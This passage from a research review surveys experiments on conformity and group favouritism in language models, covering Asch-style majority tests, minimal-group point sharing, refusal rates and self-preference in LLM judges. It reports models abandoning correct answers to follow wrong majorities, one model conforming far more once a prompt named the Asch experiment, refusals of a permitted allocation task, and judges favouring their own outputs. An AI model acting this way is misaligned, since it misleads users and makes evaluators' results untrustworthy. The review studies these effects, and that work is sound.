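In Asch's experiments, a single ally sharply reduced conformity. Soffer and colleagues tested this in language models by having the fourth of the seven participants give the correct answer. Without labels, average conformity was about the same (14.1%, compared with 13.3% when all seven were wrong). All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more, in one case by almost 10 points. The small and medium models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the correct participants approached a majority, so their conformity seems to depend more on how many participants give each answer than on having an ally.

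With colours, it mattered which group the dissenter belonged to. These are the rates for a Blue receiver:

| | All seven wrong | A Blue source is right | A Green source is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue majority** | 16.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% |
| **Green majority** | 4.2% | 2.2% | 5.4% |

The 22.5% is surprising because the receiver made the Blue majority's mistake more often when a Green source gave the correct answer than when no source did. If the receiver merely gave Green sources less weight, a correct Green source should help a little or not at all.

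One explanation is that the receiver avoids an answer because a member of the other group gave it, which would be divergence in the proper sense. Another is that the dissenter makes colour predict the answer. When all seven sources are Blue, colour doesn't distinguish one answer from another. When six Blue participants answer C and a Green one answers B, a receiver that has just read that it is Blue will also answer C if it continues the pattern. When six Green participants are wrong and one Blue participant is right, the same pattern leads a Blue receiver to the correct answer, and conformity does fall to its lowest level.

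Whichever explanation is right, the gap between a Blue and a Green majority grows from 12 points to 20 when the dissenter comes from the opposite group. Lei and colleagues similarly found that persona similarity mattered far more when the receiver had to choose between two sources than when it saw only one. Labels seem to have the most influence when competing answers come from agents with different labels.

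When a single human gave the right answer against six AI assistants, the models followed the AI majority in 20.0% of trials, compared with 17.4% when there was no human. This is a problem for mixed teams, because the one member who could correct a shared mistake may well be an outsider.

### Reasoning before answering

In all these trials, the researchers told the model to reply with only a letter. They then repeated the experiments but told it to explain its reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. Conformity in the neutral condition fell from 13.3% to 6.7%.

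The effect of the colours shrank even more. Blue sources now raised conformity by 1.24 percentage points, to 8.0%, and Green sources lowered it by 1.97, to 4.8%. The increase for Blue is barely significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.0485) and would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Reasoning removes about three-quarters of the label's effect when Blue and Green are compared directly, leaving a gap of 3.2 points (confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0). Soffer and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they conclude that reasoning "neutralizes" the group effects. They compare each group with the neutral condition, but comparing the two groups directly is a better test of whether the label matters.

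This may help explain why Li and colleagues found a much larger match effect in persuasion (about 8 points) than on science questions (under 2). Only the science questions required the agents to justify their answers, and the two effects are close in size to those found here without and with reasoning, respectively. The tasks differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but the contrast between facts and opinions may matter less than it first seemed.

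We can't tell from this result why writing out a solution removed the colour effect. The reasoning may have corrected a snap judgement, or the written solution may have weakened a mere habit of continuing patterns by putting a lot of relevant text between the sources' answers and the receiver's own.

### Labels without a shared group

Soffer and colleagues also replaced the colours with safety credentials. One wording described the sources as "safety-aligned" or unaligned systems, and the other described them as "safety-audited" or unaudited agents. Only some of the prompts specified whether the receiver itself had the credential.

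The figures of 19.6% for sources with a credential and 6.2% for sources without one are averages over the two wordings, from the trials that did not state the receiver's standing. For "safety-aligned" alone, the rates are 19.2% and 4.4%. These differences of 13 to 15 points are slightly larger than the whole gap between Blue and Green, and they are entirely source effects.

A safety audit doesn't make a system better at logic puzzles. But a model may still treat the label as a general sign of quality, or treat "unaligned" as a warning, so the credential is probably somewhat relevant to the task. Its effect shows that a small cue can change how credible every receiver finds a source. Personas such as "data scientist" and "artist" carry the same risk.

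When the researchers did give the receiver a standing of its own, both effects appeared together. The table averages the two wordings.

| | Sources with the credential | Sources without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver has the credential** | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| **Receiver lacks it** | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Matching pairs average 17.65% and mixed pairs 10.9%, so the match effect is about 7 points. Sources with the credential have an advantage of about 14 points over those without it. If the researchers had tested only receivers with the credential, they would have found a gap of almost 21 points, two-thirds of which comes from the source's credential rather than from sharing a group. Receivers without the credential still followed sources with it more than sources without it.

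The paper describes the credential as dominating group membership, and the calculation supports this. The calculation also shows that the match effect persists when the labels carry meaning, although it is smaller than the 11-point effect for colours. The two effects are only loosely comparable, because conformity to Green sources was already so close to zero that there was little room for a larger effect.

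As with colours, a correct dissenter increased conformity to the wrong majority. When the receiver's standing was unstated and the majority had the credential, adding a correct source without it raised conformity from 19.6% to 28.6%. No source in these trials shared a group with the receiver, so a correct answer can increase conformity to a wrong one just because it comes from the less trusted kind of source. The similar result with colours is therefore weaker evidence of group loyalty than it appears.

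### What the colour swap leaves open

The swap controls for any preference for a particular colour. It doesn't control for effects that depend on the receiver and the sources having the same colour, and sharing a category is only one possible cause of such effects.

The split between favouring Blue and discounting Green depends on the neutral trials, where the sources have no group and the prompt never mentions groups. If the text about groups in the other trials made a model 3 points less likely to follow anyone, a shared colour would actually raise conformity by 6 points and the other colour would lower it by 6, an even split with the same gap of 12. Llama-3.2-3B conformed less even to its own colour than in the neutral trials, which suggests that the text can have this kind of effect.

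*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a neutral baseline is less simple than it looks. Hu and Qu asked six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters a question, inserted six lines endorsing a wrong answer, and asked again. When the lines had no speaker and only repeated "The answer is B", the models changed 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to check their answer. Attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%.

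A label that indicates only that somebody is speaking thus reduced conformity by 9 points, about as much as the Green label did. The same may not have happened in Soffer and colleagues' trials, because the reduction varied between models and their neutral trials already number the participants. But we can't assume that adding a label has no effect. Comparing Blue with Green avoids this problem because both have the assignment and labels, so the case for a match effect should rest on that comparison rather than on either group's difference from 13.3%.

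Hu and Qu's results also mean that much of the 13.3% may come from repetition rather than social influence, since seven participants who answer C put the letter C in the prompt seven times.

Repetition is harder to rule out as an explanation of the gap itself. A Blue receiver's instructions contain "Group Blue" twice and "Group Green" once. In the in-group trials, "Group Blue" then appears seven more times, each time next to the wrong answer. The prompt therefore contains seven examples of how a line about a Blue participant ends, and the receiver has to produce the next one. With Green sources, it contains seven examples for the other colour and none for the receiver's own. A model that only continues text could therefore conform more to its own colour. Swapping the colours does not rule this out, because the in-group label is still the one repeated in the receiver's instructions.

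On this account, the model would use the group label much as it might use a matching file name. Developers would still need to worry about the resulting errors, but calling the behaviour favouritism would be misleading. The evidence doesn't rule out this account, including the effect of the dissenting source and the weakening under reasoning.

The prompt also names two groups and places the receiver in one of them, even when all seven sources are Blue. This may suggest opposing sides, as it seems to for people. A model may also infer opposing sides because its instructions open by describing a study and end by assigning it a colour, and its training text presumably includes accounts of Tajfel's experiments. A receiver that plays the part of a participant in such a study would favour its own colour, whichever it was.

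*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested whether models respond differently to the same wrong draft when its source is described differently. GPT-4o-mini abandoned a correct answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft came from "a teammate", 25.0% when it came from an unverified tool, and 28.1% when the prompt named no source. The corresponding rates for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 15.6%, 12.5% and 15.6%. Each rate is based on 64 questions, so the test could have missed a difference of several points. The word "teammate" seems to have added nothing, even though it implies being on the same side, which an arbitrary label like "Group Blue" doesn't. This may be because the prompt mentioned no opposing team.

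The match effect for colours is several times what Li and colleagues found on science questions, though it would be odd if sharing a colour affected a model more than sharing a gender or a race. Reasoning accounts for part of the difference, and the number of sources, seven instead of one, may account for some of it too. The rest could easily come from wording that draws attention to the groups.

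### Groups named by random letters

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, used a minimal group with a different prompt, which helps with some of these problems. They tested 12 open models that accept images, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. In one task, the model is shown three coloured squares and must decide whether square A or square B matches the one in the middle. Other tasks use lines and dots. They kept only images that a model judged correctly with near certainty when alone, then added up to ten replies from earlier participants who all chose the wrong option. They measured the probability that the model assigned to the wrong option rather than counting its answers.

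For the minimal groups, the researchers drew letters at random on each trial, told the model that it would be "divided into groups with other participants", and gave it one letter. They put either the same letter or a different one before every reply. According to the paper, conformity rose markedly when the letters matched and fell when they differed.

Drawing new letters each time, like swapping the colours, prevents a preference for a particular letter from consistently favouring the same role. The prompt also puts less emphasis on competition between groups. In trials with matching letters, it names only one group, although the word "divided" implies that there is another.

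Repetition remains a possible explanation, and the letter labels may add to the problem. The possible answers are A and B, so a receiver in Group B may see the letter B in its instructions, before each reply and as the wrong answer. If Bellina and colleagues drew labels from the whole alphabet, only a small share of trials would have this overlap, so it probably doesn't explain the result. Soffer and colleagues chose colours instead of letters because letters can suggest grades or a ranking.

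The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Bellina and colleagues report that a shared identity increases conformity by up to 60%, but that figure is for the most responsive models and averages over nationality, ethnicity and minimal groups. They show the minimal-group result separately only as curves for one model, Qwen2.5 32B, on the colour task. Telling a model that it and the others are Japanese may have a much larger effect than giving them a shared letter, and the average would hide the difference. The experiment is decent evidence that the effect extends beyond one prompt and beyond written questions, but it shouldn't be used to estimate the effect's size.

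Two of their other experiments are relevant to how labels affect conformity. Conformity rose by about 15% on average across the models when the replies were attributed to scientists, judges or policemen instead of "participants", and it fell when they were attributed to children or chatbots. These are source effects, on a task that requires no specialist training.

In the other experiment, the researchers noted beside each reply that the participant was either "right here" or some metres away, up to ten. Models conformed less to distant participants, by up to about 30% in some models, and showed a similar reduction for replies given some minutes earlier. Being ten metres away doesn't make a person worse at matching colours or put them in a different group. Models apparently give less weight to a source when almost any cue in the prompt marks it as remote, and a different group letter could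 be one such cue. If so, a shared category would be enough to raise conformity, as the categorisation account holds, but categories would have no special role.

Bellina and colleagues also found that most models conformed more when told that others would see their answer. They varied this separately from the groups, so we don't know whether the effect of a shared label would mostly disappear when answers were private, as the preference for fellow psychology students did.

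### Frontier models

These experiments used models that are small by the standards of late 2026, and model size affects conformity in general. Weng and colleagues measured how often a model kept its correct answers against six scripted participants whose earlier answers had made them look reliable or unreliable. The rate rose from 19.6% for a Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters to 57.6% for one with 72 billion. In Soffer and colleagues' neutral trials, models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed more than 20% of the time in only two of 36 combinations of model and task. The influence of labels might disappear in much stronger models simply because those models would no longer conform.

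In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) give a reason to doubt this. They tested six recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled the gap 100 times to establish which words it tended to use. It then chose between listed words, both alone and after reading that other participants had all picked the one it was less likely to choose.

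With ten participants, the share of a model's answers that matched the participants' word rose by 49 percentage points on average if the model had often used that word itself. The share rose by 30 points for a word the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and did not rise for a word with a very different meaning. For words the models had often used, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Frontier models evidently follow others, but only towards answers they already find plausible.

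This experiment used no group labels, so we can't learn from it whether a shared label would increase conformity. Related studies of arbitrary labels in newer models measure behaviour other than conformity. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tests how OpenAI and Claude models share out points, and *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that neutral colour names are enough to produce factions in teams of agents.

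Soffer and colleagues' method would probably fail to detect same-group conformity in a frontier model. It selects questions that the model answers correctly alone, then has the sources give a wrong answer. The better the model, the more often it will easily recognise that answer as wrong. Conformity to both Blue and Green sources would then be near zero, even if the model would follow sources of its own colour when unsure. Testing for that would require sources to disagree with the model on questions where its own answers vary.

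## Language-model experiments on sharing out points

Sharing out points doesn't depend on knowing the right answer, so Tajfel's task can reveal group favouritism even in very capable models.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task close to Tajfel's. They had 64 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play students at the same school, assigned them to two groups at random, and asked each one to choose columns from 13-column matrices. Column 7 treats the two recipients equally. When one recipient comes from each group, lower-numbered columns give more to the one from the chooser's own group. The table shows the average column chosen.

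| Out-group loss per point of in-group gain | Both recipients from own group | Both from the other group | One from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 6.78 | 6.72 | 4.67 |
| About 1 point | 6.84 | 6.88 | 4.17 |
| About half a point | 6.78 | 6.47 | 2.84 |

The agents clearly favoured their own group when the group labels were arbitrary. When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of one matrix, the agents' choices moved towards the other end, so a habit of picking low numbers doesn't explain the favouritism.

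The agents' aim is less clear. Every step towards the in-group also gives its member more points, so these matrices can't show whether an agent would accept less for its group to get further ahead, as Tajfel's boys did. In the matrix with the largest shift, the two recipients together gain 5 points in column 1 but lose 4 in column 7, so an agent that cares about the total also has a reason to move away from the middle. The prompt also states that the chooser's own outcome depends on what others give it, so Rabbie's explanation that choosers expect help from their own group could also apply.

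### When the chooser can keep the points

Wang and colleagues' agents lose nothing by favouring a group, because they can't keep any points. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested what happens when agents can keep points. Chen's experiments used 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

Chen puts eight agents, A1 to A8, into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent's history is a log of what it gave and received, with everyone's group, in lines such as "A7 (Blue team) gave you (Gold team) 4 of 10".

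Each agent then makes a series of one-off decisions about two candidates, one from each group. Chen runs every decision as a separate call to the model, so that it can't remember the previous ones, and varies whether the prompt includes the history and the candidates' labels. Favouritism is the in-group candidate's points minus the out-group candidate's. Two subtractions separate the influence of the label from that of the history:

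label effect = favouritism with labels but no history − favouritism with neither

history effect = favouritism with labels and history − favouritism with labels but no history

Chen shuffles the group names for every set of eight agents, so a general preference for one name cancels out.

The task has two versions. In the costless version, the agent must give away all ten points. In the version with a stake, it can keep some of them. The table gives both effects, in points, for half of the 18 models.

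| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, with a stake | History effect, costless | History effect, with a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.72 | 1.53 | −0.24 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
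| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

If GPT-4.1-mini splits points evenly when it sees no labels, a label effect of 6.23 means it gave about 8.1 points to its own group and 1.9 to the other. When it could keep points, the label effect fell to 1.84. The label effect also fell in all twelve OpenAI models where it had been above 3 points in the version without that option. When the models could keep points, the history effect was larger than the label effect in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models.

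Chen concludes that the bare label matters mainly when agents can favour their group without giving up points of their own. This is true of the number of points, but it overstates how much less the agents favoured their group, because an agent that keeps most of its points has few left to divide unequally. Without a history, agents in the stake version kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. An agent that kept 7.75 and gave the remaining 2.25 to its own group would have the same label effect as GPT-5.6 Terra, even though it gave the other group nothing.

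The share of the points given away is therefore a fairer comparison. In a smaller run, an agent with the option to keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6 points, so it gave roughly 4.3 points to its own group and 1.7 to the other. Its own group received 72% of what it gave, compared with about 81% for GPT-4.1-mini in the version without that option. On this measure, the label kept most of its influence.

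The same problem affects the history effect, in the opposite direction. Agents with a history kept at most 2.8 points in all but two of the OpenAI models. They therefore had more points to give away and could favour one recipient by more, so part of the history effect is greater generosity.

History still clearly matters. Its effect grew as Chen increased the number of rounds from none to 20, although GPT-5.6 Terra was close to its maximum after only two. The effect also extended to two newcomers. Chen introduced them in a single line of the log, giving their groups and stating that nobody had dealt with them yet. With a stake, the history raised GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism between these newcomers by 3.49 points, almost as much as between agents it had played with.

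Chen's results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Across four wordings of the costless task, the label effect varied by 3 to 5 points, and replacing "group" with "team" raised it to the maximum of 10 in two models. In the stake version, rewriting the prompt as plain prose reduced GPT-4.1-mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10. Nine stronger models kept a history effect above 2 points under every wording, so the finding is much more secure for them than for GPT-4.1-mini.

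### Copying what others do with their points

An agent might favour its group because it has become attached to it, or because it has seen others favour theirs. To distinguish the two, Chen replaced the real ten rounds with scripted ones. Four of the scripts are:

- **Polarised:** each group favours itself.
- **Even:** everyone splits the points equally.
- **Reversed:** the agent's own group favours the other group.
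- **Conflicting:** each group favours itself, but the in-group candidate has been stingy to the agent and the out-group candidate has been generous.

The table shows favouritism in the stake version. Chen hid the candidates' labels here, but the agents could recognise the candidates by their handles.

| Model | Polarised | Even | Reversed | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
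| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Favouritism nearly vanished when everyone had shared evenly, and all 18 models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. This is strong evidence against fixed loyalty to the in-group. Chen interprets the results as conformity to the group's observed behaviour.

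Repayment could also explain why agents favour their own group. If Blue agents favour Blue, a Blue agent receives more from them and may be returning the favour. In the conflicting script, the 11 stronger OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, which shows that individual records matter. The four smallest still sided with their own group.

Chen tested whether agents were responding to individuals or groups by giving the candidates new handles and leaving the history unchanged. With labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, because the agents could no longer tell who had done what. With labels visible, the new handles made no difference in 11 models and changed favouritism in the rest by at most 1.4 points. Reciprocity towards individuals therefore explains the favouritism that remains when labels are hidden, but not the favouritism that appears when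 they are visible.

A further experiment by Chen is evidence against the idea that agents repay a whole group for its members' generosity. Chen moved agents to a new group and had them divide points between two strangers, one with the old label and one with the new. Agents running on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the new label, although their history was with the old group. They seem to have learned a rule that group members favour one another and applied it to whichever group they were in.

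It is also unclear whose behaviour the agents copy. Chen ran two more scripts, one showing agents only their own past choices from the polarised history and the other showing only other agents' choices. GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism was 5.07 in the first and 4.21 in the second. A model can continue its own earlier pattern by being consistent, without any influence from a group.

### Why points can't stand in for conformity

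Chen's results make it risky to treat favouritism in points as evidence that agents conform more to agents with the same persona. In the polarised script, both groups favour themselves, so an agent that copied all seven others equally would learn to favour its own group, just as an agent that copied only its own group would. It would then give its own group more points without being any more inclined to follow that group's members.

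An agent can also conform only to its own group and still show no favouritism in a test with points. If its group shares everything evenly, the agent will copy that and share evenly too. A researcher who wants to know whether a receiver adopts answers from its own group more often therefore has to measure that directly.

A model that shares points evenly in one setting can show favouritism in another, so even splits alone do not establish that it is indifferent to groups. Among the newest models, GPT-6 Astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies when it played the ten rounds for real, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly. But Astra's favouritism rose to 5.61 points after the polarised script. It was 4.96 when Astra saw only the scripted choices of others and 0.23 when it saw only its own. Astra apparently shared evenly in the real games partly because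 every other agent was also Astra and had shared evenly from the start.

Opus 5.5 gave more to the other group after seeing its own group do so, but hardly favoured its own group after seeing both groups favour themselves. Training may have made it reluctant to favour its own group, though Chen didn't test the cause. Other participants' answers still swayed it in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment.

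### Visible labels over 500 turns

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) let groups of 20 agents interact for much longer. On each of 500 turns, the simulation paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent chose an action such as complimenting, cooperating, criticising or staying neutral. Fixed rules converted the choice into a change in trust on a scale from 0 to 1. A compliment added 0.15, cooperation 0.20 and a neutral reply nothing. Lee called the groups Kappa and Tilon and tested six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

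When the prompt showed the labels, all six models treated their own group better. The average change in trust per turn was 0.011 (OLMo) to 0.054 (Qwen3) higher for in-group partners. Qwen3's gap is equivalent to about one extra compliment every three turns. By the end, agents' trust in their own group was 0.014 to 0.100 higher than their trust in the other group. When Lee hid the labels, both gaps were close to zero.

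Lee likens the difference between hidden and visible labels to the claim in self-categorisation theory that a category affects behaviour only when something brings it to mind. However, the agents with hidden labels never learned which group a partner belonged to, so they couldn't treat the groups differently. Their result confirms that the simulation doesn't produce a bias by itself, but it provides little evidence about what brings a category to mind.

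The final trust gaps partly reflect the simulation's rules. A compliment raises trust on both sides, and the agents read their current trust scores before they act. Lee ran the same rules without a language model and found that complimenting one's own group ten percentage points more often produces a trust gap of 0.119 after 500 turns. The gap per turn is a better measure of what the models do. In Lee's long interactions, even this measure combines the effect of the group label with the effect of past interactions, because an early compliment raises a score that the agent reads later. Chen's one-off decisions separate the two effects.

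Lee's experiment provides evidence on whether the effect depends on repeating the group labels. The usual prompt contained up to 21 labels, since every agent in the list of trust scores had one. With only the agent's own label and its partner's, the final trust gap was 34% to 80% as large as with the usual prompt, depending on the model. So repeating the labels many times strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. However, the two remaining labels still match when the agent and its partner belong to the same group.

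### Uneven refusals

Some models refuse to share out points by group. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave a minimal group task to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One version used Klee and Kandinsky groups, and another used invented groups and a coin toss. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. In some conditions, Bose added a one-sentence persona describing the agent as either warm and cooperative or sceptical and independent-minded. The table shows how often the model refused.

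| Groups | Prompt names the experiment? | No persona | Warm persona | Sceptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Coin toss | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Coin toss | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Refusals like these can make comparisons between agents with and without personas misleading. Bose measures favouritism as the in-group's points minus the out-group's, divided by the total, which can be calculated only when the model shares out the points. Suppose this figure is 0.22 both without a persona and with the warm persona in the second row of the table. If the model would have split the points evenly in every trial it refused, the averages over all trials would be 0.17 without a persona and 0.21 with one. If it would have given everything to its own group in those trials, they would be 0.41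 and 0.24. Favouritism could therefore be higher with the persona or without it, even though the measured figures are the same.

How much refusals distort the results depends on why the model refuses. If it refuses at random, the remaining trials are still a representative sample. But the model may well be more likely to refuse when it would otherwise have discriminated, and then the group with more refusals will look fairer than it is.

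Researchers can also miss refusals. Bose's software at first counted them as badly formatted answers, because it searched for straight apostrophes in phrases such as "can't" and the model had used curly ones. Researchers who discard unreadable answers without looking at them could easily make the same mistake. The problem seems smaller in conformity experiments, since gpt-oss-120B seldom refused Bose's version of Asch's task.

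### Acting out a known result

A model that does the task may be reproducing the result from accounts of Tajfel's work in its training data. Wang and colleagues' set-up resembles the original especially closely, including the schoolchildren and the number of participants.

Chen's costless task also resembles Tajfel's procedure in some ways. Deleting only the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of ten-to-nothing splits from over half to 25%. Chen attributes the label's large effect in this version to the agent having nothing to lose, but that was still true after the deletion. The deleted sentence describes a feature of Tajfel's procedure, so removing it may have made the experiment less recognisable. Chen's data don't show which explanation is right.

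The history effect is harder to explain as recitation of Tajfel's findings. Chen points out that a model reciting them would not favour the other group after seeing its own group do so.

Models could also have learned from ordinary writing to favour their own group, without recognising any experiment. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are" and found biases similar to those in people. In Lee's simulation, a Qwen3 agent explained a neutral reply with the words "Since we are from rival groups". The prompt had never described the groups as rivals, so the idea came from somewhere in the model's training.

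Recognising a test for bias might also reduce favouritism, because a model trained to avoid discrimination may then split the points evenly. The even splits by Astra and the two Claude models are therefore weak evidence of what these models would do in a setting that doesn't resemble an experiment.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, examines how often models recognise an experiment. The researchers gave six frontier models the instructions from 576 simulations of social behaviour and asked what each simulation was for. The models were right in 65.2% of cases. Older models scored 50.8% in a pilot, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the rise may partly reflect a different selection of experiments. In each study of bargaining or dividing money that the researchers could score, at least half of the models recognised the purpose.

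Experiments on conformity did only slightly better, with about 84% failing the same test. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of what they are testing. However, a model that recognises the purpose when asked might not have thought of it unprompted, or changed its behaviour because of it.

Bose's version of Asch's task shows how much that awareness could matter. gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt described the task as routine, but when the prompt named the Asch experiment, it did so in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after stating the correct answer. The name may have worked as an instruction to conform, so this doesn't show that the model would behave the same way if it identified the experiment by itself. Naming the experiment had almost no effect on two Llama models, so researchers need to check for this problem in each model they test.

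## Experiments that separate announced identity from writing style

Most of the conformity experiments so far kept writing style constant, but agents in a working team write their own messages. Agents that run on the same model or play the same persona tend to write alike, so an agent could conform more to those that share its model or persona because their style is similar to its own, even if the group label has no influence.

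Two agents running on the same model start from the same word probabilities, so they tend to use the same phrases and ways of setting out an argument. A persona shifts those probabilities in much the same way for every agent given it. For example, an instruction to play a pirate makes nautical words more likely.

Subtracting receiver and source effects doesn't remove the influence of writing style, because pirate prose is more predictable to a receiver that is also playing a pirate. A preference for predictable text would therefore raise conformity specifically in matching pairs, even if the agents had no notion of a group.

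### Do models favour their own writing?

Researchers measure how predictable a text is to a model by its perplexity. The model reads the text and gives each word a probability based on the words before it:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per word)

If the model gives every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if the probability is one in fifty, the perplexity is 50. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because it picked words it had given high probabilities.

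Most of the evidence on whether models favour text like their own comes from studies in which models judge answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) distinguished self-preference (favouring one's own outputs) from self-recognition (telling them apart from other texts). They found that the two were correlated in judgements of news summaries. Later that year, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler explanation. They suggested that judges favour text with low perplexity, and that the judges' own text happens to have it.

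By 2026 much of the original effect looked doubtful. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to spot a wrong solution, so choosing its own wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean it favours itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checked whether the judge chose that one less often. On questions from many academic subjects, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more than it chose other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 62.0% of the time, 19.3 points more than it chose other models'.

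Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. On the kind of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 even favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own inferior ones by 18 to 23 points.

Perplexity doesn't fully explain the self-preference that remains. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models check whether answers met specific requirements, such as passing a code test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed failed answers from unrelated models. Among the texts most predictable to the judge, this ratio was still 1.48 for code, but only 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for following simple instructions.

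The code result varied more with recognition. The ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This doesn't show that recognition caused the leniency, since the outputs a judge recognises may also be those that most resemble its usual reasoning. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages and found that preference correlated with perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation.

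Familiar text may therefore have a modest advantage that varies between tasks. A judge also has less to give up than a receiver, which must abandon its own answer to conform.

### Recognising a persona by its prose

Models may be able to tell from the text alone that a source resembles them, though the evidence on self-recognition is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues in which models picked the answer they thought best, regardless of who had written it. But G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants were much less uncertain about the next word when continuing their own text than when continuing text from elsewhere. Tran (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, found that 13 of 25 open models internally represent their own messages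 differently from other messages.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), Llama-3.1-70B played 22 characters, including a librarian, a professor, a pirate and a dragon, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles as each of them. It then read the summaries, again in character, and answered whether it had written them. When the reading and writing personas were the same, it gave an average probability of 78% to having written the summary. Each persona's summaries were claimed most readily by that same persona.

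The personas also formed two broad clusters. The librarian, the professor and the model's default assistant character tended to claim one another's summaries, and so did several of the more theatrical characters. This wasn't always mutual. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 97%, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 30%.

Claims of authorship didn't depend only on how predictable a text was, since the assistant correctly denied writing famous passages that it had memorised and found highly predictable. For the more theatrical personas, a better guide to these claims was how much more predictable a text was to the persona than to the default assistant.

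This study used a single model and measured claims of authorship rather than conformity, but it suggests that style is a greater problem for some persona experiments than for others. A nurse and an accountant probably write more alike than a pirate and a librarian, so similar style is less likely to explain why agents with ordinary professions favour others with the same profession.

### Hiding who wrote what

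If receivers responded only to style and content, hiding the sources' identities should make no difference. Choi and colleagues tested this in debates among five agents running on the same model. Each agent read its own previous answer and one peer's answer, both with full reasoning. The standard prompt labeled which answer was the agent's own and which was the peer's, while the anonymous version presented both as the opinions of unnamed agents, in random order.

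Their model of debate predicts the effect of anonymity. In the model, each answer adds to the receiver's belief by a weight that depends on who gave it. Suppose an agent has 3 units of belief in its own answer, 2 in the peer's and 1 in a third option. It then adds a weight of 2 to the peer's answer and 1 to its own, which brings the total to 9. It adopts the peer's answer with probability (2 + 2) ÷ 9, or 44%, and keeps its own with probability (3 + 1) ÷ 9, also 44%.

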